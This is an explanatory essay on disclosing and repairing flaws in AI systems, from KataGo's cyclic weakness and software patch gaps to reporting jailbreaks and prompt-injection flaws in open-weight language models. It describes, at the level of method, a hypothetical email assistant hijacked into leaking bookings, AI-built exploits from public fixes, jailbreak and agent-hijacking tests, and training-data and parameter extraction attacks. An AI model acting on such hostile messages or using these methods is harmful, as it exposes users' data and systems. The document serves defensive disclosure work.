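The finder of a flaw may not know whether a closed engine shares it. Wang and colleagues were still trying to get access to FineArt when they first discussed the misjudged positions in public. FineArt's owner could have tested a few such positions in minutes, so a finder can usefully send the owner test cases without proving that the system is vulnerable.

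Every additional recipient makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 2%, this is about 10% for five recipients and 64% for 50. A finder can limit the risk by first telling the developers who need time to prepare a repair, and waiting until shortly before publication to tell those who only have to install it. Someone also has to track the contacts and dates, which is one reason researchers have proposed a coordination centre for flaws in AI systems.

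None of this was worth much effort for a weakness in Go-playing programs. By publishing the attack, the researchers reached every developer at once, including those they might not have thought to contact.

### How old copies of KataGo stay in use

Users can update KataGo's engine and its network separately. The setting that helps prevent early passing is in the engine, but the training on loops changed only the network. A network from 2022 therefore still has the cyclic weakness, even when it runs on the newest engine.

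According to *v1.7.1* of the study program KaTrain, users can get the latest network from KataGo's public training run by choosing "download models" in the settings. Anyone who didn't take this extra step would have kept the network they had.

KataGo, the engine bundled with KaTrain, changes only when KaTrain's developers publish a new release. Version 1.18.0 included KataGo 1.16.5, and version 1.20.0 moved to KataGo 1.18.1. A user who stays on 1.18.0 keeps the older engine, whatever KataGo's developers have published since.

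Even a user who installs every update may not be running the new engine. KaTrain's developers report in the notes to version 1.20.0 that Macs with Apple processors had never used the engine bundled for them. A repair to the bundled engine would have had no effect on those computers.

Old versions also remain available for download. KataGo's *Releases* includes one with a known bug that can make the network compute incorrect values on some systems. A notice directs readers to a newer release, but people who downloaded the faulty version earlier and never returned to the page won't see it.

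Deleting old versions would not remove the copies people already have. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that people can redistribute open-weight models and run them on private systems where nobody can monitor them. Deletion would also make research harder, because researchers need the older versions to trace when a repair began to work.

A better approach would be to label each archived network with the attacks known to beat it. Someone would have to test the networks individually, because a flaw in the newest version may not affect an older one in the same way. The cyclic adversary that beat the newest 2022 network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one.

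How much a repair helps overall depends on how many people install it. Suppose the original cyclic adversary wins 97% of its games against the old network and none against the new one. If 80% of users have updated, it still wins

0.20 × 97% = 19%

of its games against users picked at random. An attacker who can tell which users have not updated will do much better.

### The patch gap

In open-source software, attackers may see a fix before most users can install it. Developers often add the fix to the public code first, then test it and include it in a later release. The time between the fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. During this gap, an attacker can study the change, work out the flaw in the old code, and attack people who are still running it.

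The AI company Anthropic looked at 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code in web pages. The median time between a fix becoming public and the release that contained it was 19 days. That is fast for an industry where companies often take weeks or months to repair their systems.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an attacker with few resources could use this gap. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information public when each Firefox version came out. The model then had up to 48 hours to develop an attack that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page.

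GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A new attacker would therefore probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack, but much less for each later one.

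Attacks on the most recent versions needed a flaw that nobody had published, in addition to the public fixes. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which repaired it in the release of 27 October. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them too. The team cautions that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and mentions Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has since become available.

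Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one release may still be visible for seven days before the next. An attacker who needs two days to develop an attack from the fix then has five days to use it before ordinary users can install the update, and longer against users who update late.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to general release. Keeping all the code private would offer less protection than it once did, because AI models are getting better at reconstructing readable code from a finished program.

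### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws became public before anyone outside a small group could install a fix.

One of the PHP flaws had been known in some form since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's security team could not agree on a repair that would not break other software. Nobody had shown how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, so the work repeatedly stalled.

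The security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, and the PHP Foundation security team made the repair its top priority. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws during audits. Since several groups had found them, attackers might have too.

PHP's developers planned to publish the fix on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. That was longer than the 45 days CERT/CC usually allows but within Project Zero's 90. The developers sent the fix early to distributors, which package PHP for their own users, so that everyone could release it at the same time.

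The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks on 20 October, including an anonymous forum post and a screenshot of a tool for exploiting one of the flaws. Another security company then publicly confirmed the flaws. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, one person who spread the news had not known about any restrictions.

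Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details people needed to protect themselves. They also left out the measure that would have helped until the fix arrived. Developers who tell many parties about a flaw should therefore have accurate temporary advice ready to publish if the news gets out.

After the leak, the developers brought the release forward to 21 October. They couldn't publish it immediately because they were still packaging the fix. Early that day, the distributor Chainguard released its repaired version before the others. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while everyone else waited for it.

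Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision by citing reports of attacks. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) attributes the observation to Amazon. These were attempts, and the PHP Foundation found no working attack among the examples circulating on the evening of 20 October.

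Evidence of real attacks would have been a good reason to bring the release forward for everyone. It is a weaker reason for one distributor to act alone, because its early release protected its own customers but put other PHP users at greater risk.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026) had reported in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the feared mass attacks on websites had largely not happened.

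In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a member of the PHP Foundation's security team discusses how installing the fix was slower than updating a browser. Many operators first had to find out whether they used PHP at all, then locate the right package and check that it had installed correctly.

Many servers could not get the official fix, because the PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, reported a version too old to receive updates. These figures don't show which servers an attacker could break into. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

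*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP had released a further update because its October repair was incomplete. Even operators who had updated promptly had to update again.

### From software to trained networks

The flaws in Firefox and PHP were in ordinary code, whereas KataGo learned to misjudge loops. Old copies pose much the same problem in both cases, because a neural network is also a file that someone has to replace.

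During the patch gap, when a fix is public but not yet installed everywhere, a change to ordinary code can show an attacker which lines were faulty. Retraining alters a network's parameters in ways that nobody can simply read, so an attacker would learn more from new training material, such as the positions with looped groups of stones in KataGo's public training games.

Sharing a repair is also harder. PHP's developers could fix the code once for each supported version and let distributors pass on the fix. Leela Zero and KataGo have separately trained networks, so Leela Zero's developers cannot copy the part of KataGo that now handles loops better. They could train their own network on KataGo's looped positions if they still had the people and hardware. Users of an abandoned engine would probably do better to switch to one that somebody still maintains.

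A version number is less informative for a neural network than for ordinary software. An operator who knows which PHP version a server runs can look up its known flaws, but a user who knows that a KataGo network has trained on loops can't tell from that which cyclic attacks still beat it. Developers who release a retrained network should therefore list the attacks they tested and the search settings they used in the release note, and update it when someone finds a new attack that works.

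## Reporting flaws in openly released language models

Like KataGo's networks, open-weight language models are distributed as downloads that nobody can recall. But failures are harder to define in language models than in KataGo, and whoever finds one may have to report it to several organisations before anyone can repair it.

### What changes from Go

KataGo's mistakes make people lose games, but a language model can do more serious harm by giving dangerous medical advice, revealing private data or helping someone attack a computer. Some models also run as agents, which use tools such as email on a person's behalf, and a stranger may be able to take control of one by sending it a message.

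Language models have no single measure of whether an attack works, as Go has in the win rate, and different tests of the same model can support different conclusions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building such an attack but stated no malicious purpose. CAISI also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. These often made the answers less detailed, so a test that only counted how often the model answered could have overstated the danger.

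A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. A developer who tries a request 20 times has a 67% chance of missing a harmful answer that appears 2% of the time, and it takes about 150 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

How much a flaw matters also depends on whose copy of the model the attacker uses. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists hostile prompts. A new jailbreak adds little to what they can already do. It matters far more to a business that offers the same model to the public, because customers can send the model messages but can't alter it.

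### Following one report

Suppose a company publishes a language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A smaller firm trains the model further to handle customers' email and publishes the adapted version there. A travel agency uses that version as an assistant that reads and answers its email. A researcher suspects that a stranger could email the agency and get the assistant to forward another customer's booking.

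Because both models are public, the researcher can test them at home with invented customers and leave the agency's service alone. In 100 trials each, the adapted model gives away a booking 31 times and the original 12 times. The smaller firm's training has apparently made the flaw worse, but the original model already had it. Several parties can now do something about it:

| Who receives the report | What they can do | Who is still exposed |
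|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | Require a person to approve each reply | Other businesses using the adapted model |
| Firm that adapted the model | Retrain it, publish a new version and warn known customers | Anyone who keeps the old version |
| Original developer | Train and test the next model against the flaw | Users of every model adapted from the old one |
| Hugging Face | Put a warning on the model's page or stop downloads | People who already have a copy |

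The researcher should tell the agency first, since it can protect its customers the same day without retraining. If the researcher told only the original developer, the agency might stay exposed for months. Even after the developer repaired the original model, the repair would not help the agency until the smaller firm had repeated its own training on the repaired model and the agency had installed the result.

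The researcher may not know which other businesses use the adapted model, and the smaller firm may not know either. If the flaw comes from a common way of training models, other developers' models probably have it too.

### Why "flaw" and not only "vulnerability"

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for handling reports of AI flaws. Its 34 authors include security researchers, lawyers and AI company employees. They want AI researchers to adopt three practices from software security: filing standard reports, running disclosure programmes and protecting people who look for flaws.

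Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) uses the word "flaw" because security channels usually accept only vulnerabilities, and much of what goes wrong with AI involves no attacker. Its examples are invented facts and racial bias in medical imaging, which can harm patients through biased diagnoses that nobody intended.

The follow-up paper *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy about an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers tend to call a condition that may lead to an incident a hazard, while security specialists tend to call it a vulnerability.

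An exploitable weakness like KataGo's trouble with loops is one kind of flaw. The wider term keeps people from discarding a report just because it was filed under the wrong heading, but it also makes a report easier to dispute. Nobody can deny that KataGo lost a game, but a developer may disagree that its model's answer violated an implied policy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues accept that any definition of a reportable flaw involves a choice about how AI should behave.

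### What goes into a report

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe the standard form. For the travel agency's assistant, the researcher might fill it in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The exact files of both models, with the settings used |
| Time | The dates of the tests |
| Description | A stranger's message can make the assistant reveal someone else's booking |
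| How to reproduce it | The test messages and invented customer records |
| Policy violated | The agency's promise to keep bookings private |
| Tags for setting priorities | Security, personal data |
| How often it happens | 31 of 100 trials with the adapted model, 12 of 100 with the original |

Longpre and Appel recommend the last entry for any flaw in a model's output. The developer can use it to work out how many attempts a fair check needs, and everyone can compare it with the figure after a repair.

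For the first entry, developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need the model's name, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, which can affect what the law requires. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

A report of a flaw in an open-weight model may need to state more than the model's version, because people often run compressed copies that store each parameter in fewer bits. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also warned that hosted copies might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

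### Disclosure programmes and legal protection

A report is of little use if the developer has no way to handle it. Longpre and Appel ask developers to set up a reporting programme with a public policy, a broad definition of what people may report and clear rules for testing. Reporters should be able to stay anonymous and still talk to the developer while it reproduces and repairs the flaw. The proposal also includes flaw bounties, which are payments for useful reports about safety as well as security.

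Many companies offer only an email address for reporting flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. They also report that Google DeepMind and Meta, which have both published open-weight models, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and prefers that people report them through the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let people flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it.

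Researchers may also fear the consequences of reporting. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and either restriction, read broadly, could cover ordinary safety testing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage this work by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. The 2025 proposal asks developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts unless there is evidence that they broke the published rules.

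A researcher who tests a downloaded copy of an openly released model has no account for the developer to suspend, and the developer may never learn of the test. The licence can still restrict what people do with the model. Researchers also need a travel agency's permission to probe its live service, even if the model behind it is public.

The legal position has improved somewhat. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against bringing criminal charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. It is less clear whether research on a model's unsafe behaviour counts as security research. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January to close that gap. It is a standard text that organisations can adopt to authorise AI testing and promise legal protection. An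 organisation can waive only its own claims, so researchers testing a product that involves several companies may need the same promise from each.

### A centre for flaws that many developers share

The cyclic attack on KataGo also beat engines that other teams had trained separately, and language models often share flaws too. For shared flaws, Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive a report, work out which data suppliers, developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies need it, and pass it on. It would also set publication dates for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

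At present, the person who finds a flaw has to report it to each affected developer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both.

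The nearest thing to such a centre is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website that Zhu and colleagues launched on 1 July 2026. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and their answers determine which questions follow. Another opening question covers child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The site does not accept this material and directs those reporters to the proper authorities.

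A report has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The reporter can download the report or choose who should receive it, such as developers, incident databases or CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* compares the site to the platform that CERT/CC runs for software.

When it launched, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It routes reports but does not confirm flaws, set deadlines or settle disputes, so no one yet does most of the centre's proposed work.

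Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Seven of the organisations were AI developers, none of them Chinese. Yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. A reporting system for open models will miss some of the most important ones unless Chinese developers take part.

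### Objections

Easier reporting could overwhelm the people who read the reports. The number of reports of flaws in ordinary software is already growing fast, and AI tools add to it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, the official in charge of vulnerability coordination at the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that some of these tools find valid flaws while others may find "things with less value". A form that sends each report to twelve organisations also lets a mistaken report waste time at all of them.

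Supporters of a standard form reply that it makes each report quicker to assess. This may be true, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave measuring its effect on reporting rates and assessment times to future research. The 12 existing systems they surveyed require different amounts of information: one of OpenAI's forms has four compulsory fields, while a form from CISA has at least 18. A coordinator that reproduced each flaw before forwarding it would save recipients more work than any form could, but it would need staff and computers to run the models.

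Developers and researchers also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade reports against unpublished rubrics and have a reason to grade them low, because a successful jailbreak is embarrassing. People who report flaws have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade can bring them more money and credit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies publish their rubrics, allow appeals to an independent expert, and disclose how often they overrule the expert. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has published a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks, but other kinds of harm still need one.

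A severity scale for open-weight models should measure what an attacker gains beyond what they could already do with the downloaded weights. A jailbreak for the public version of GLM-5.2 might deserve a low grade if the only people it helps could remove the safeguards anyway. The travel agency's flaw would deserve a higher grade because it lets a stranger act on someone else's system.

A third worry is that a full report may be dangerous. It might contain instructions for a weapon, or an attack that works on a dozen systems, and a central collection of such reports would attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports on its own servers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is repaired or an agreed period has passed. Repairs to an open-weight model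 never reach every copy, so some details may have to stay private permanently.

### OpenAI's public challenge

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and invited the public to search the smaller one for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported a prize fund of $500,000 and noted that gpt-oss-20b can run on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people could take part without a laboratory's equipment.

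The contest ran until 26 August on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each team could submit up to five separate findings. It had to support them with reproducible experiments, supply the results as structured data files, and describe its method, the kind of attacker it assumed and the lessons it learned. The rules required much of what Longpre and Appel want in a flaw report.

More than 5,900 people registered interest in the contest and over 600 teams competed, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML. The prize fund came to less than $850 per team, so most of the work was poorly paid or unpaid. MCML's own team finished in the top 20 with a study, presented as a research paper, of weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for managing AI risk, announced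 that its entry was among the ten the judges chose. It concluded, in line with its commercial interest, that businesses need to oversee the whole system around a model when the model acts as an agent.

The challenge asked for flaws that nobody had identified before. This rewarded originality but gave teams little reason to measure how often a known flaw occurs or to check whether an earlier repair works. The challenge was also over by that September, so anyone who found a flaw in gpt-oss-20b then needed another way to report it.

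People could download the model from the first day, three weeks before the deadline for entries, so any repair had to go into a later model or into the software around this one. A year later, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can still change every copy of a model before its weights are published. Two weeks is short for a public contest, but a smaller group of invited testers could use the time.

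### Testing without the developer

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show that outsiders can test a model on their own once its weights are public. For GLM-5.2, CAISI staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on servers they controlled, using Z.ai's recommended settings and sending nothing to Z.ai's own service. To rule out a mistake in their set-up, they repeated two of the company's published tests and got matching results. They finished on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release.

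Testing the American models in the same comparison required more cooperation. CAISI accessed them through online services. To measure their full abilities, it used non-public versions of three models with some safeguards switched off.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a September 2025 study of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better ten months later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, and none worked on it. When an automated system searched for new attacks,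 it succeeded against GLM-5.2 sooner than against the American models, but later than against the other open-weight models in the test.

As with KataGo, the attacks already in circulation made the defender look safer than a fresh search did.

Independent tests can also correct a developer's account of its own model. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months, partly because it used private tests that DeepSeek could not have trained for. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. A model's abilities also matter for flaw reports, because a jailbreak does more damage if the model is good at attacking computers.

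There is reason to want a second opinion on CAISI's DeepSeek study, which the US commerce secretary presented as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's official duties also include helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Anyone can download the models and repeat the public tests, but outsiders cannot check the private tests.

CAISI's work also does not extend to repair. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the body's current name, lists duties such as evaluating foreign systems and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in them, but helping foreign developers fix flaws is not among them. An American company can use the results to decide against a model, and Z.ai can read them too. The OpenAI contest, by contrast, gave detailed findings to the one company that could train the next version.

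### Do vulnerability registers accept a model's behaviour?

Software developers track known flaws through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public register that gives each flaw its own number. Numbering language model flaws in the same way would help the travel agency find out whether one affected its assistant.

CVE accepts flaws in AI products, but a model's behaviour on its own is a poor fit. Minutes from the CVE Board describe a draft guide on when AI flaws should receive a CVE number. The working group behind the guide stressed that most problems arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. The chip company NVIDIA argues more strongly against giving numbers to model behaviour. If someone copies a model by sending it unlimited questions, for instance, NVIDIA blames the service that allowed them. The one grey area it sees is a model trained on deliberately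 poisoned data, because the poisoning can create a reproducible fault specific to that model.

KataGo is a difficult case for this view. No one had poisoned its training data, but its weakness with loops was also specific to particular network files, and anyone could reproduce it. If those two properties make poisoning a candidate for the register, it is hard to see why the origin of the fault should matter to a user deciding whether to replace the file.

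A related list, run by the non-profit MITRE, classifies types of weakness rather than individual cases. It now has an entry for products that pass outside text to a language model in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish it from the developer's instructions. The travel agency's assistant fits that description. If the firm sold the assistant as a product, it might get a CVE number, but the original model probably would not, even though it has the same tendency.

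The rules may still change. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined entries from 2021 to 2025 and said it was unclear whether the register was ready for AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants at a July meeting found gaps in how the programme assigns numbers and identifies products, but reached no clear consensus on how far to change it. Meanwhile, people can report a model's behaviour to the AI Vulnerability Database or the AI Incident Database, which accept reports about any developer's system, though neither is yet a standard place for operators to look before they install a model.

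### What EU law requires

Two laws may soon give developers less choice about reporting, at least in the European Union. Both apply mainly after something has gone wrong.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers from most of its documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with its parameters and details of its architecture. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, whether or not the weights are open. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

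Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical care, to report serious incidents. They normally have 15 days, and less for a death or a major disruption. Systems released under an open licence are not exempt. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which this duty depends, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

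A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. A researcher's demonstration that a model could cause such harm does not count as one, so neither duty would require the developer to report it.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

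Free and open-source software falls outside the Act unless someone supplies it as part of a business, so a volunteer project like KataGo would probably have no duty to report flaws. Organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. How the Act applies to open-weight models is less certain. Its definition of open-source software requires open source code, which many developers of these models keep private. It also defines software as computer code, and a file of trained parameters published alone may not count as code.

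A firm that sold the travel agency's assistant as a finished product would have a clearer duty to report. If it learned that a thief had used the flaw to steal bookings, it would have 24 hours to send the first warning. The researcher's tests on invented customers would not trigger this deadline, although the Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily.

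## How closed systems compare

The owner of a closed system decides who may look for flaws in it, how much they can see and often what they may publish. In Go, AlphaZero is a close comparison to KataGo because DeepMind researchers trained an opponent against their own copy of AlphaZero, using much the same method as the attack on KataGo.

### The attack on AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues wanted to estimate how exploitable programs are in games too large for an exact calculation. Like the KataGo researchers after them, they trained a second program against a fixed one and let it use the fixed program's own network to predict that program's replies.

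The team trained a new version of AlphaZero as the target. Without search, its Go network won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The trained opponent still learned to beat it at every level of search the team tried, although the weakness took much longer to find when AlphaZero searched more. In the 2022 version of the study, the opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move.

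The 2020 version attributes the wins to the scoring of dead stones. Both players passed when the board was almost full. AlphaZero predicted a win, but it lost because the computer rules left its opponent's dead stones on the board.

Timbers and colleagues also worked out why search did not prevent this. The network gave passing such a low probability that the search did not explore it until the very end of the game. The network then rated the pass as a certain win. In one position, further search cut that estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

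The same method had mixed results in chess. It beat a chess network saved after 50,000 training steps but not networks with 100,000 or more. The later networks were hardly robust, since without search they could not beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. The team thinks the opponent being trained never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The KataGo researchers avoided this problem by training first against weak networks from the public archive.

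### Was it the same weakness?

The 2020 attack on AlphaZero resembles the pass attack on KataGo because both depend on dead stones and computer scoring. But a search of 32 visits per move was enough to protect KataGo, while AlphaZero lost at every search level tested.

Adam Gleave, of the KataGo team, thought the two teams had found different weaknesses. The 2020 version of the DeepMind paper shows one final board, which looked unlike his team's games and had no sign of a captured loop. He could not be sure without the order of moves, and the 2022 version gave even less detail about how the attack worked. He encouraged the DeepMind researchers to publish full game records, but they had moved on to other projects and had little opportunity to revise the paper.

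An outsider with a copy of the network could have settled much of this in an afternoon by testing whether it misjudged looped positions. With full game records, a Go player could at least have recognised the strategy.

How much the AlphaZero result adds to the evidence from KataGo depends on which weakness DeepMind's opponent exploited. Gleave and colleagues had argued that two teams finding different exploits in different programs was strong evidence that AlphaZero's method itself is vulnerable. If DeepMind's opponent used only a scoring error, its wins are not evidence of a weakness to loops. AlphaZero may well have had that weakness too, since KataGo's adversary began using loops only after the researchers had blocked early passing. Engines that outsiders could download, such as Leela Zero, provide better evidence that the loop weakness is widespread.

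### Searching through someone else's service

Outsiders could not use DeepMind's copy of AlphaZero, but companies sell access to most closed language models, so anyone with an account can test them. A large search for weaknesses through such a service would be expensive and easy for the company to notice.

The search that found KataGo's cyclic weakness gives an idea of the scale. The adversary played about 1 million training games. If each lasted 250 moves, KataGo made 125 million of them. The adversary also consulted KataGo's network at roughly half of its 600 visits per move:

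125 million × 300 = 37.5 billion requests

Even at a hundredth of a cent each, these queries would cost $3.75 million, and the service's owner would surely notice them. A service that returned only KataGo's chosen move would also leave out the probabilities that the adversary used to plan its traps.

If the owner of a closed system finds in its records that a researcher has broken its terms of use, it can shut down the researcher's account, sometimes halfway through a study, unless it has promised not to.

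A closed model may change during a study. Suppose a researcher gets a harmful answer in 12 of 100 trials on Monday and in 2 of 100 on Friday. The company may have retrained the model, put a filter in front of it or sent the requests to a different model. A filter might catch the researcher's wording but miss the same request phrased differently. Some companies let customers choose a dated version, which makes comparisons easier until the company withdraws it. With KataGo, anyone can run the old and new networks side by side for as long as they like.

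Testers who need more access to a closed system than an ordinary account gives must get the owner's agreement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. By contrast, the US government's testers could download GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

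### Two early disclosures

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 show that people with only ordinary access can still find a serious flaw, and that a company can respond quickly when told about one.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised during training. For about $200 in queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal details. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the team compared ChatGPT's output with about nine terabytes of text from the web and could not count memorised passages missing from that collection. For several open models, the team could check its counting method against the actual training data.

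The team found the flaw in ChatGPT on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August. It published its findings on 28 November, after 90 days, the same period that Project Zero allows. It also shared them with the developers of the openly released models in the study. The attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model the team tried.

A few days after publication, the technology site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was answering such requests with a warning that they might break its terms. This blocked one way of extracting the text but did not remove it from the model. When the researchers announced the study, they had said that stopping a particular attack is easier than repairing the weakness behind it. KataGo's first round of retraining had a similar limitation.

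In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of a closed model's parameters through its normal paid service. For two of OpenAI's smaller models, they obtained the whole final layer for less than $20. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters, worked with the company to confirm the result and then deleted the data.

The researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and some others that might be open to a variation of the attack. By the time the paper appeared in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had made the attack harder by changing their services, so customers did not have to install anything.

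The paper also covers a larger model, GPT-3.5, but omits the layer size that the team measured. OpenAI could check the figure, but readers had to rely on its confirmation. OpenAI's cooperation therefore made the study more reliable but made parts of it harder for others to repeat.

### Bug bounties

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for useful reports of some weaknesses in their systems. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first participant who could use a single jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten prohibited questions about biology and chemistry. It selected the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

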